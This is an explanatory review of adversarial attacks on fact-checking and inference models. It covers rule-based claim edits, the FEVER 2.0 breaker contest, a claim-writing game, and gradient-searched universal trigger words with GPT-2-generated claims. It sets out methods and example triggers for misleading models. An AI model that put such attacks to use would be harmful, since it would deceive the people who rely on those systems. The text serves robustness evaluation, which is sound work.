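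Other rules depended on the words in the sentence, and their labels were less certain. One replaced a word with its antonym, changing "I love the Cinderella story" to "I hate the Cinderella story", and labelled every pair a contradiction. At least two of three annotators agreed with that label for only 86% of the pairs they checked. The same model scored 15.1% on this test, well below chance, because models tended to answer entailment when two sentences shared most of their words.

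A rule can also reveal a failure without showing its cause. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to test whether the word "not" pushed models towards answering "contradiction". Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average, but the models answered "neutral" more often rather than wrongly answering "contradiction" more often, so the extra words probably mattered more than the negation.

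Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned the writing of rules into a general method, CheckList. The tester goes through a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple new examples with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
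- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

The last two types compare a system's answers before and after the change, so they work on unlabelled text. For the first type, the tester writes a template with slots, such as "I didn't [positive verb] the [thing]", and a program fills in every combination. A language model can suggest words for the slots, and the tester then sorts the suggestions.

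In late 2019, the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90% to 100% of very simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Google's service also rated 34.6% of tweets as more positive after a negative phrase was added.

In a user study, 18 people had two hours each to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with only the list of abilities found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. Adding the templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but most of the increase in bugs found came from knowing what to test.

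### What rules still find in language models

The systems of 2018 and 2019 learned from one dataset, and the rules exploited that dataset's patterns. Large language models have been trained on far more varied text, so a change from "X was directed by Y" to "Y is the director of X" should cause them fewer errors. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) applied 16 kinds of edit to FEVER claims and tested the altered claims, with evidence, on three language models given only instructions and, for comparison, on a BERT model trained on FEVER. The table shows the attack success rate in percent for some of the edits.

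| Edit | BERT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions ("did not" to "didn't") | 13.5 | 17.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 13.5 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| "And true is true", three times | 14.6 | 22.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| Swapped letters | 23.5 | 32.0 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Shuffled words | 22.2 | 37.8 | 17.1 | 16.0 |
| Look-alike digits and symbols for letters (50%) | 48.2 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 34.3 |

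Edits that keep a claim readable had little effect on Mistral and Gemma. The high rates for BERT and Llama on these edits are suspect. Most claims contain nothing to contract and no number to spell out, yet BERT's accuracy fell from 94% to between 81% and 82% for contractions, expansions, spelled-out numbers and synonyms alike. Such different edits should not have almost the same effect. Formatting differences between the original and altered claims could explain the similar drops, and some of the printed examples have extra spaces or missing capital letters.

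The edits with the highest success rates damage the text, and FEVER's guidelines exclude misspelled claims. Mamta and Cocarascu treat all 16 edits as label-preserving and give no correct rate, but the assumption fails in one of their examples. A letter-swapping edit changed 1997 to 1979 in the claim "1997 was the year No Way Out was released", but the label stayed SUPPORTS. Llama and Gemma answered REFUTES, which is correct if the evidence gives 1997, and the score counted both answers as errors.

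Rules that edit numbers give a better test of more capable models. *NumPert* applied them to real claims from fact-checking sites, then checked the altered claims by hand and removed the invalid ones. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The models read a claim and its evidence and answer true or false. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Every edited claim in it was originally true and should now be judged false.

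| Claims | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original true claims | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Different number, written in words | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| Range that excludes the true number | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Random number of the same length | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| Minus sign added | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Digits replaced by "#" | 19.7 | 17.0 |

Both models did better on most of the edited claims than on the originals, partly because they lean towards answering "false". They rejected more than a fifth of the true claims, and the same tendency raises their scores when the right answer is "false". Edits that don't change the label are a useful check on this. GPT-5 scored between 73% and 77% on true claims with a number written in words, rounded or replaced by a range containing it, about the same as on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, run without extended reasoning, accepted 82.7% of the original claims but only 43.9%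 after an edit that turned a number into a range, such as "25 percent" into "between 20 and 30 percent".

The minus signs seem to expose a real weakness, although the result for GPT-5 is based on only 51 claims and has a margin of error of about 13 points. The "#" result is harder to accept. Aarnes and Setty label these claims false because the number is missing, but a claim that unemployment fell to "###%" does not contradict evidence that gives the figure. A careful reader might call the claim incomplete, but the models could not choose that label. Without the "#" claims, GPT-5.4 Pro's average over the edited claims would rise from 74% to about 87%.

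## Writing claims by hand, or letting a model draft and people label

A rule can only rework claims that match its pattern, and the new claims rely on the same evidence as the originals. A person can write about a fact that no existing claim covers, combine several Wikipedia pages, or choose words that a search will not connect with the evidence. The FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019 gives the best measure of how much this freedom helps, because the organisers ran every team's claims on the same eight systems and checked every claim by hand.

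### The contest

The contest had three phases. Builders first submitted fact-checking systems. Three new ones qualified, and the organisers added the four best entries from the 2018 contest and a baseline. Breakers then submitted up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels, with evidence for every SUPPORTS and REFUTES claim. Thorne and Vlachos had capped the submissions so that people could check each claim. In the last phase, fixers could use half of the breakers' claims to improve their systems, while the organisers kept the other half as a hidden test set.

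Three breaker teams qualified. TMLab, from Samsung's research institute in Poland, labelled drafts from a language model and wrote other claims itself. CUNLP, from Columbia University, wrote claims by hand and also used rules. NbAuzDrLqg, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote about half of its claims by hand and generated the rest from a template. The organisers also entered a version of their hand-written rules. The test set sizes below come from *DeSePtion*, the CUNLP team's paper (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020). Potency is again the average error rate multiplied by the correct rate.

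| Team | Test claims | Raw potency (%) | Correct rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 78.80 | 84.81 | 66.83 |
| CUNLP | 501 | 68.51 | 81.44 | 55.79 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 79.66 | 64.71 | 51.54 |
| Rule-based baseline | 498 | 60.34 | 82.33 | 49.68 |

All three teams had higher potency than the rules, but only TMLab had a higher correct rate, and by just 2.5 points. The teams did better because their claims were harder, not because more were valid.

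The ranking is also less certain than the scores make it look. If we treat each test set as a sample of what the team's method would produce, TMLab's 11.0-point lead over CUNLP has a margin of error of up to 10.7 points. NbAuzDrLqg's 1.9-point lead over the rules is well within its margin of about 10 points.

A fourth team, Papelo, submitted only NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which disqualified it. Its potency was 64.79%, close to the winner's, and its correct rate of 91.00% was the highest in the contest. NOT ENOUGH INFO claims are easier to get right in one respect, because they need no evidence.

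The systems did poorly on the attacks. DOMLIN, the new system with the best FEVER score on ordinary claims (68.46%), had a resilience of 35.82%. Papelo's own system, which had answered NOT ENOUGH INFO to most of the rule-based claims in the earlier comparison, again had the highest resilience, 37.31%, although six of the other seven systems scored higher on ordinary claims.

### How the winning team's model drafted claims

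GPT-2 continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a user can steer it only through the text that comes before. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), in *TMLab*, added a second input, a list of target words that the continuation should contain. Their Generative Enhanced Model (GEM) estimates the probability of the next token as

$$P(p_{n+1} \mid c_1,\dots,c_k,\; t_1,\dots,t_m,\; p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

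where c stands for the tokens of the preceding text, t for the target words and p for the tokens generated so far. Ordinary GPT-2 has no t.

To train GEM, the researchers hid a sentence from a Wikipedia article and gave the model the sentences before it, along with 20% to 60% of the hidden sentence's words as targets. They sometimes added a few words that didn't belong, so that GEM would learn to ignore them. GEM then predicted the hidden sentence and the text after it. It got 53% of the tokens right, compared with 43% for a GPT-2 trained on the same text without target words. The target words help mainly with the hidden sentence, where the researchers estimate that GEM got up to 93% of the tokens right.

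GEM drafted a claim in five steps:

1. The program picked a random Wikipedia article, A, and a second article, B, to which A linked in its first five sentences.
2. It mixed sentences from both articles to form the preceding text and put A's title at the end, so that GEM would continue from the title.
3. It took 20% to 60% of the words in B's second sentence as target words, and left that sentence out of the preceding text.
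4. GEM wrote a claim about A using words from B.
5. Filters removed claims under 30 or over 200 characters, near-copies of A's first sentence, claims with numbers or dates that A did not contain, and claims with words found nowhere in Wikipedia.

For example, article A was about Remmina, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and article B was about the Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which Remmina uses. GEM's claim began "Remmina is a standalone RDP client for Windows" but then stated that it must run on a Linux system.

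The filters don't check whether a claim is true or even coherent, so people had to. Two linguists labelled each draft independently, and they agreed on only 58.5% of the drafts. REFUTES claims made up 72.6% of the drafts, NOT ENOUGH INFO 13.7% and SUPPORTS 4.3%, while the other 9.4% contained language errors. The team then found the evidence sentences by hand.

The shortage of true claims is unsurprising, because the method attaches words about one subject to another. Niewiński and colleagues also suspect that GPT-2 tends to make factual errors. The contest required equal numbers of each label, so the team wrote 51 of its 155 claims by hand. Getting 51 true claims from GEM would have meant labelling nearly 1,200 drafts.

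The hand-written claims used tricks such as double negation, comparisons and words with several meanings. One reads "There is a fashion house with a word meaning 'sweet' in its name." A system has to identify Dolce & Gabbana to find the evidence.

These claims contributed more than their share to the victory. The average system got about 16.8 of TMLab's 79 claims right, based on the raw potency of 78.80%. It also got about 16.8 of the 44 accepted GEM drafts right, so the systems solved practically none of the other 35 claims. The organisers had rejected 12 of those 35, and most of the remaining 23 were probably hand-written. From these figures, the share of TMLab's claims that were both valid and failed works out to 63.6%, slightly less than the official potency because the systems failed practically all the rejected claims.

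### Which attacks worked

CUNLP designed its attacks around evidence that is hard to assemble. Hidey and colleagues had found that an earlier system of theirs retrieved all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, but for only 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed more. Their multi-hop claims therefore require facts from more than one page. For example, they extended the claim "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film" by adding that its director was a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. A system has to find the film's page, identify Shane Black as the director, and then check his page.

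Other CUNLP claims require reasoning about time. A rule changed "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005" or "before 2008". People wrote the harder ones, including a claim that the Indiana Territory's first governor was still alive when Indiana became a state. To check this, a system must identify the governor as William Henry Harrison and compare his death in 1841 with Indiana's statehood in 1816. People wrote 438 of the team's claims and rules produced 387. A synonym-swapping program produced another 174, and people removed the bad ones.

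NbAuzDrLqg's main attack compared the sizes of places. Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, give the example "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh." Nerva is in the province of Huelva, which covers 10,148 km², and Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252 km², so the claim is false. To work this out, a system has to find the area of Huelva, which the claim doesn't mention. The template always gives the right label if the underlying facts are right, because a part cannot be larger than the whole.

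Thorne and colleagues report how the eight systems did on each type of attack, counting only accepted claims. A lower FEVER score means a more effective attack.

| Attack | Who or what wrote the claims | FEVER score (%) | Correct labels (%) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab: paraphrase | People | 0.00 | 43.06 | 9 |
| NbAuzDrLqg: size comparison | Template | 0.00 | 16.12 | 38 |
| CUNLP: multi-hop with time | People | 8.33 | 24.48 | 24 |
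| CUNLP: date manipulation | Rules | 27.53 | 34.18 | 94 |
| CUNLP: word replacement | Program, then people removed bad cases | 28.87 | 29.08 | 71 |
| CUNLP: multi-hop | People | 31.54 | 51.64 | 130 |
| TMLab: GEM drafts | Model | 38.07 | 40.63 | 44 |
| CUNLP: two claims joined | Rules | 38.25 | 42.50 | 50 |
| CUNLP: unverifiable detail added | People | 55.63 | 55.63 | 20 |
| NbAuzDrLqg: ordinary NOT ENOUGH INFO claims | People | 76.39 | 76.39 | 18 |

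The GEM drafts were not especially hard for the systems, which failed on 62% of them, compared with 69% of CUNLP's accepted claims. A 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues reports a FEVER score of zero for the GEM claims, but that score is for the paraphrases TMLab wrote by hand.

The team wrote those paraphrases by rewording Wikipedia sentences with terms from unrelated texts. The systems got the label right 43% of the time but never with the recorded evidence, which suggests that the rewording made retrieval fail. They labeled only 16% of the size comparisons correctly, well below the 50% that guessing between SUPPORTS and REFUTES would give. Kim and Allan had expected the systems to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO.

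Some of these rows rest on very few claims. With nine paraphrases, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. A system that could solve 38% of such claims would fail all nine only about 1% of the time, so the paraphrases were probably harder than the GEM drafts, but there are too few to estimate by how much. The score for the GEM drafts has a margin of about 14 points, which covers every CUNLP attack except the two at the extremes. The zero for size comparisons is firmer because it comes from 38 claims, although one template produced all of them. The "±" figure that the contest paper gives with each score, which is 0.0 for the nine paraphrases, measures how much the eight systems differed, not the sampling error.

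The labels also affect the comparison, since a system needs no evidence to get a NOT ENOUGH INFO claim right. Hidey and colleagues report that the systems failed on 88% of multi-hop claims labelled SUPPORTS and 93% of those labelled REFUTES, but only 50% of those labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. TMLab wrote its own claims to fill the SUPPORTS category, while the GEM drafts included NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, so part of the difference between TMLab and GEM may come from the labels.

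A system can also get a FEVER score of zero because the attacker's list of evidence was incomplete. Another of TMLab's hand-written claims, "K2 is not the highest mountain in the world", follows from either the page on K2 or the page on Everest, but a system that returns a page the team did not list gets no point. Kim and Allan tried five claims on seven systems while developing their attacks, and only one of the 35 answers had both the right label and the recorded evidence. They note, however, that four of the five claims may have many other sets of evidence.

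### A game that rewards hard but fair claims

The contest organisers had to remove invalid claims after the teams had written them. In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) tried to discourage people from writing such claims by building a game in which Google employees wrote claims to fool one another.

Each writer received a random Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false claim and marked the one or two passages that proved or disproved it. The screen showed which passages a keyword search would return for the claim and highlighted the words that produced those results, so the writer could avoid them. Other players, the voters, then saw two claims and had to pick the false one. Voters could earn up to 120 points but lost some for each second that passed and each piece of evidence they requested.

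If the voter chose correctly, the writer received the points the voter had lost; otherwise, neither scored. Apart from a bonus for claims that voters liked, a writer therefore earned most from a claim that voters got right only after losing many points, and nothing from a mislabeled claim that misled the voter.

The game produced 12,968 claims, and voters chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and models had got wrong, a group in which faulty claims should be most common. Two had the wrong label and two lacked necessary evidence. This fault rate is lower than that of any of the three qualifying contest entries. However, the checks differed, and the game had no NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, whose labels are often hard to settle.

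The game's claims were also harder to judge from their wording alone than FEVER's. Given only the claim, a classifier was right 79.1% of the time on FEVER and 61.9% of the time on the game's claims. FEVER's false claims often contain phrases such as "is only" or "did not", while the game's have few such signs. Given the correct evidence as well, a BERT model got 93.3% of FEVER's claims right and 78.1% of the game's. Keyword search found 28.3% of the evidence for the game's claims in its first ten results, compared with 53.2% for FEVER.

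The players used many of the same methods as the contest teams. Among the 50 difficult claims, 26% depended on the order or timing of events, 26% on other reasoning and 22% on paraphrase. For example, one player wrote that Charles Evans Hughes "shuffled off this mortal coil in Massachusetts". Another 16% led to a passage that was related to the claim but did not settle it, which misleads people as well as search programs.

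In *SUCEA*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 200 of the game's claims. GPT-4o-mini, given passages from a neural search program, got 67.5% right, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then had the model split each claim into parts, search for evidence on each part, rewrite the part using what it had found, and search again. Accuracy rose to 75.0%, and the share of claims with at least one relevant passage in the top ten rose from 47.5% to 54.0%.

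The rewriting worked by restoring the names and background that the human writers had left out and the key terms they had replaced with vaguer ones. One claim called *Sons and Lovers* its author's third novel without naming D. H. Lawrence, so the search missed a passage about "the third published novel of D. H. Lawrence". The search found the passage once the model had added the name.

Much of the difficulty of these claims therefore comes from finding the evidence. However, the 7.5-point gain amounts to only 15 claims. The models also date from 2024, so the results don't show how hard the claims are for current systems. The researchers suspect that the models sometimes answered from memory instead of from the passages. If so, hiding the evidence would matter less for a model that knows more.

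### What hand-writing buys and what it costs

The main advantage of writing claims by hand is a wider choice of facts. No rewrite of "X was directed by Y" would make a system look up where the director came from, and rewording an existing claim would not produce the comparison between Harrison's death and Indiana's statehood. People can also target a particular weakness, as Hidey and colleagues did after seeing how rarely their system found two pieces of evidence.

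Manual work limits the number of claims a team can produce. TMLab submitted 155 claims and NbAuzDrLqg 203, out of a possible 1,000 each. Only CUNLP submitted all 1,000, and rules or a program produced more than half of them. The rule-based attack described earlier produced nearly 30,000.

Writing claims by hand does not guarantee the right label either. NbAuzDrLqg includes hand-written claims about matters that Wikipedia describes as unclear, all labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. One claim was that Arnold Droz-Farny proved the theorem named after him in 1899, while Wikipedia says he stated it that year and that it is not clear whether he had a proof. The annotators judged the label wrong for 17 of the 20 such claims they checked. Kim and Allan could not tell whether the annotators had taken the "not clear" sentences as evidence or found other pages. The writers consistently applied their own reading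 of the label, so they repeated the same error, much as a faulty rule would. Having a second person label a few of the claims early on would probably have exposed the disagreement.

People can supply the idea behind a set of claims and let a template write them. For the size comparisons, Kim and Allan realized that a system would struggle to find a region that the claim did not name, and a template then produced 100 claims that exploit this. The annotators rejected about a fifth of the claims they checked, mostly for bad grammar, and no system solved any of the rest.

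## Generating claims without a human step: trigger words and a language model

All the teams that qualified for the FEVER 2.0 contest relied on people to write claims, label them or remove the bad ones. Atanasova and colleagues tried to automate all three steps. To find words that mislead a fact checker, they built on a method from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which developed it for other tasks.

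### One trigger for every input

Most attacks need a different change for each sentence. A universal trigger is a word or short string that an attacker can add to any input to push the system towards a chosen answer. Finding one requires access to a model's internals, but anyone can then copy it and use it. The search looks for the trigger t′ with the lowest average loss:

$$\arg\min_{t'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t';\, t))\big]$$

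Here t is an input from the dataset 𝒯, f(t′; t) is the model's output when the trigger precedes that input, and ỹ is the answer the attacker wants. The loss ℒ is low when the model gives that answer with high confidence.

Testing every word in the vocabulary would mean running the model separately for each one. Wallace and colleagues avoided this with a shortcut from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of those numbers. If the current trigger word has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, the loss after the swap is approximately

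$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the program picks the word with the lowest second term. It needs only one gradient to rank the whole vocabulary. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the current word were (1, 0), the candidate (1.2, 0.6) and the gradient (0.5, −2). The swap changes the embedding by (0.2, 0.6), so the estimated change in loss is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−2) = −1.1, and the candidate should bring the model closer to the wrong answer.

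The estimate is reliable only for small changes, but the embeddings of two words can be far apart. The program therefore runs the model on the most promising candidates, for example the top 20, and keeps those with the lowest actual loss. It averages the gradient over a batch of inputs so that the trigger works on many of them, and repeats the process with new batches.

HotFlip originally changed single letters. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P made a news classifier move a story about Soweto's 100th birthday from "World" to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues warned that swapping whole words is riskier because it can change the correct answer, as when "good" becomes "bad". So they swapped only closely related words of the same part of speech and left function words alone. With these limits, they could mislead a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences,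 2% of those it had classified correctly.

Adding words to an input allows stronger attacks, and in some tasks it doesn't change the right answer. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The phrase is nonsense, so the reviews are still positive. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words such as "amazing" from their search for trigger phrases, because those words could change a review's sentiment.

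They also attacked systems that answer questions about a passage. Adding a string of question words and punctuation containing "new york" before the passage made one system answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. Changing only the city name in the string to "los angeles" made the system answer "los angeles" 49.2% of the time. Like Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, these strings usually don't change the correct answer.

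### When the trigger changes the right answer

Adding a word can more easily change the correct answer in natural language inference (NLI). Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the second sentence of each pair in SNLI, a dataset for training and testing NLI models. With "nobody", the accuracy of three models on entailment pairs fell from about 90% to 0.5% or less, and one of them answered "contradiction" for 99.43% of those pairs. But if a sentence follows from the premise, the same sentence with "nobody" in front may well contradict it, so a model that answers "contradiction" could be right.

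The models did, however, have a real weakness: they had learned to treat certain words as signs of contradiction, whatever the rest of the sentence said. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how strongly each was associated with a label in the dataset, and "nobody" came first for contradiction. They then tried other high-ranking words without any gradient search. Adding "tv" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%, although "tv" doesn't negate anything. Adding "nobody" exploits the same weakness but also changes the sentence's meaning, so its success rate doesn't distinguish the models' mistakes from their correct answers.

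Atanasova and colleagues found the same problem on FEVER. They attacked a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that they had trained to label a claim given its evidence. They supplied the evidence, so the attack tests inference but not retrieval. They scored the model by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it gives that label) and recall (the share of claims with that label that the model identifies).

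The search for single-word triggers covered six directions, one for each pair of a correct label and a wrong answer. The ten best triggers in each direction reduced the average F1 from 86.6% to 60.2%. Triggers that turn SUPPORTS into REFUTES had the largest effect, reducing F1 from 93.8% to 6.0% and accounting for 55% of the total fall across all six directions.

This direction is also where the triggers most clearly change the right answer. The three strongest were "only", "nothing" and "nobody". Across all six directions, 8 of the 18 strongest triggers (the top three for each) were negations, not counting "only", the most damaging trigger, which reduced F1 to 1.4%. But "Only Cyprus is a major tourist destination" is false, so a fact checker is right to reject it. Much of the fall from 86.6% to 60.2% may therefore come from correct answers that the scorer counted as errors.

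### Adding a similarity model to the search

Atanasova and colleagues added a second goal to the search, to keep the claim's meaning. A separate model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5, and the search favours words that keep this rating high. For each candidate word w, the program adds up two estimates of the HotFlip kind and picks the word with the lowest total:

$$\arg\min_{w \in \mathcal{V}} \Big( 0.6\,[e_w - e_\alpha]^{\top} \nabla_{e_\alpha}\mathcal{L} \;+\; 0.4\,[o_w - o_\alpha]^{\top} \nabla_{o_\alpha}\mathcal{L}' \Big)$$

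𝒱 is the vocabulary and α is the current trigger. The fact checker's embeddings are e, and its loss ℒ is low when it gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. The similarity model's embeddings are o, and its loss ℒ′ is low when it rates the altered claim as meaning the same as the original. The researchers first scaled both losses to between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the search tended to keep its starting word, so they gave the fact checker's loss more weight.

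In the abstract, Atanasova and colleagues call the second model an NLI model and its loss an entailment loss. The method section and the formula use a similarity model instead, and an NLI model is used only later, to filter finished claims. The difference matters because a claim and its negation are contradictory but still very similar, so an entailment loss would have penalised negations more directly. The similarity model gave claims with "nobody" in front an average rating of 4.17, and claims with "only" 4.63. Comparing each claim with itself gave 5.14, slightly above the top of the scale.

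The similarity term still helped. The table shows the target's F1 in percent, averaged over the ten best triggers in each direction.

| Correct label → wrong answer | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger found with similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS → REFUTES | 93.8 | 6.0 | 70.2 |
| SUPPORTS → NOT ENOUGH INFO | 93.8 | 61.1 | 71.7 |
| REFUTES → SUPPORTS | 84.6 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| REFUTES → NOT ENOUGH INFO | 84.6 | 71.5 | 77.9 |
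| NOT ENOUGH INFO → REFUTES | 81.7 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO → SUPPORTS | 81.7 | 79.3 | 82.1 |
| Average | 86.6 | 60.2 | 76.3 |

The number of negations among the 18 strongest triggers fell from eight to one according to the main text, or to two according to the appendix. The counts probably differ because the list contains both "never" and "didn", a fragment of "didn't". The attack also became much weaker, with the average drop in F1 shrinking from 26.4 to 10.3 points. In the last direction, the triggers no longer lowered F1.

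Some of the remaining damage comes from changes in meaning. "Never" reduced F1 to 4.8%, while F1 averaged 77.5% for the other nine triggers in its group. "Always" and "every" were also among the strongest triggers, and they too can change a claim's meaning. "Investors" is better evidence of a real fault, because it makes a claim ungrammatical but doesn't obviously make it false. It reduced F1 on true claims from 93.8% to 69.6%.

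Even so, FEVER's guidelines exclude ungrammatical claims, so a claim with a stray word in front is rarely valid, whatever its label. Perplexity, an automatic measure of fluency based on how improbable a text is under a language model, didn't reveal the problem. It rose only from 11.9 to 13.0 when triggers were added. To get valid examples, the researchers needed complete sentences in which the trigger fit naturally.

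### Writing claims around the triggers

GPT-2 wrote these sentences. Niewiński and colleagues had also given GPT-2 words to include, but people labelled their drafts. Atanasova and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each of the three labels, so that the choice of copy determines the intended label. The process has four steps:

1. **Training.** Each training text consists of five words, a piece of evidence and a real FEVER claim, with separators between the parts. One of the five words comes from the claim and the other four are random, so the model learns to pick a word that fits and ignore the rest.
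2. **Prompting.** The program gives the trained model five triggers and a piece of evidence.
3. **Writing.** The model continues the text with a new claim.
4. **Filtering.** The program discards claims that contain none of the triggers. An NLI model trained on SNLI then compares each remaining claim with the evidence, and the program keeps only those whose relation to the evidence matches the intended label.

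For example, the model received the words "foreign", "biggest", "major", "every" and "friends" with the evidence "Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean." It generated "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", which is the evidence without its last three words. The evidence clearly supports this claim, but the fact checker misclassified it.

This method also solves a problem with negations. Inserting "not" into an existing claim makes the old label wrong, but a model writing a new claim that is meant to be false can use "not" correctly. The label's accuracy then depends on whether the model and the filter worked correctly.

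The method takes more computing time than human time. The search for triggers took about 29 minutes with the fact checker alone and about 169 minutes with the similarity term. Training one copy of GPT-2 took about 31 hours.

The researchers generated 312 claims, half with triggers from each version of the search. Each half contained 52 claims intended for each label. Two annotators labelled every claim and rated its quality from 1 to 5, and a third settled disagreements about the label.

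| | Triggers found without similarity term | Triggers found with similarity term |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 156 | 156 |
| Average quality (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.63 |
| Target's macro F1 (%) | 53.4 | 63.5 |
| Agreement of intended and human labels (macro F1, %) | 56.6 | 60.7 |
| Human label SUPPORTS | 39 | 67 |
| Human label REFUTES | 32 | 28 |
| Human label NOT ENOUGH INFO | 85 | 61 |

The overall quality of 4.48 is high, so GPT-2 could write coherent claims around the triggers. The apparent gain in quality from the similarity term comes from the claims that people labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. Their average rose from 3.98 to 4.44, and there were fewer of them. The averages for SUPPORTS and REFUTES hardly changed.

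### How many labels were right

Atanasova and colleagues call their method fully automatic and conclude that it generates claims that meet the requirements of "label coherence and grammatical correctness". Their own annotation does not fit the conclusion about label coherence, because the intended labels matched the human ones with a macro F1 of only 58.9% over all 312 claims.

The paper does not give the share of correct labels, but the published figures confine it to a narrow range. For each label k,

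$$F1_k = \frac{2\,m_k}{52 + h_k}$$

where 52 is the number of claims intended to have that label, h is the number to which people gave it, and m is the number of claims for which the two coincide. The table gives h and the average of the three F1 scores. Only some combinations of m fit those numbers, and they put the share of correct labels between about 55% and 60% without the similarity term and between about 59% and 64% with it. Roughly four claims in ten therefore had the wrong intended label. For comparison, 89.5% of the claims from hand-written rules were valid in the 2019 comparison, where annotators checked both grammar and label.

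False claims were particularly hard to generate correctly. The researchers intended 104 claims to be REFUTES, but people gave that label to only 60 claims in total, so they judged that at least 44 of the 104 were not refuted by their evidence. The triggers may also mislead the filter. Wallace and colleagues had shown that models trained on SNLI treat words like "nobody" as signs of contradiction, so such a model might accept a claim as REFUTES because of a trigger word. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that their auxiliary models make mistakes but say these models "work well enough" to avoid further human annotation. They do not report how many drafts the filter rejected or how accurate the labels were before filtering.

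The human labels were not very reliable either. The two annotators' agreement was 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from unclear claims rather than plainly mislabelled ones, though unclear claims aren't valid examples either.

The target's F1 scores of 53.4% and 63.5% are based on the human labels. This makes them a more reliable measure of real errors, but people had to label every claim before the attack could be scored, so the method automates only the writing of claims. Without human labelling, a researcher could generate any number of claims, but about 40% of them would have the wrong label.

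The results also don't establish that the similarity term improved the labels. Agreement between the intended and human labels was only 4.1 points higher with the term, and the margin of error on the difference between two sets of 156 claims is about 11 points. This margin is approximate because it treats F1 as a simple share of correct answers. Even the 10.1-point difference in the target's F1 is slightly smaller than the margin.

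### Three of the printed claims

Atanasova and colleagues print nine generated claims that the target misclassified. Faulty labels should be most common among misclassified claims, and three of the nine show how much the validity varies.

The claim "Kamala Harris did not defeat Sanchez, 61.6% to 38.4%" is labelled REFUTES because the evidence states that Harris defeated Sanchez by that margin. The example is valid, and the target misclassified it. But the claim is a negated copy of the evidence, which a simple rule could have produced with less computation.

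**"Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region."** The evidence states that Uganda is in the region, and the label is again REFUTES. The model had to use one of its trigger words, and "against" doesn't fit. If the claim means that Uganda opposes the region, the evidence neither supports nor refutes it. The claim isn't valid because it barely makes sense and has no clear label.

One claim is that the creator of *The Suite Life of Zack & Cody* "never had the chance to work in television." According to the evidence, the show is an American sitcom created by Danny Kallis and Jim Geoghan. The claim is labeled NOT ENOUGH INFO, but REFUTES is the better label because creating a sitcom is work in television. The paper does not give the target's answer. If it was REFUTES, the target was right and the recorded label was wrong.

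The last claim is fluent and mentions only the subject of its evidence, so it would pass a check on grammar or topic. Finding the fault requires an inference that neither the claim nor the evidence states.

### Did the trigger words cause the errors?

The target's F1 was 86.6% on ordinary FEVER claims and lower on the generated ones, but the trigger words may not be the reason. The drop could also come from GPT-2's phrasing, which may differ from that of FEVER's annotators, or from the many borderline claims in the generated set. A fair control would give GPT-2 the same evidence with random words instead of triggers, and have people label those claims too. Atanasova and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger but had no such control. The Cyprus claim shows the need for one, because "major" was already in the evidence and GPT-2 might have used it anyway.

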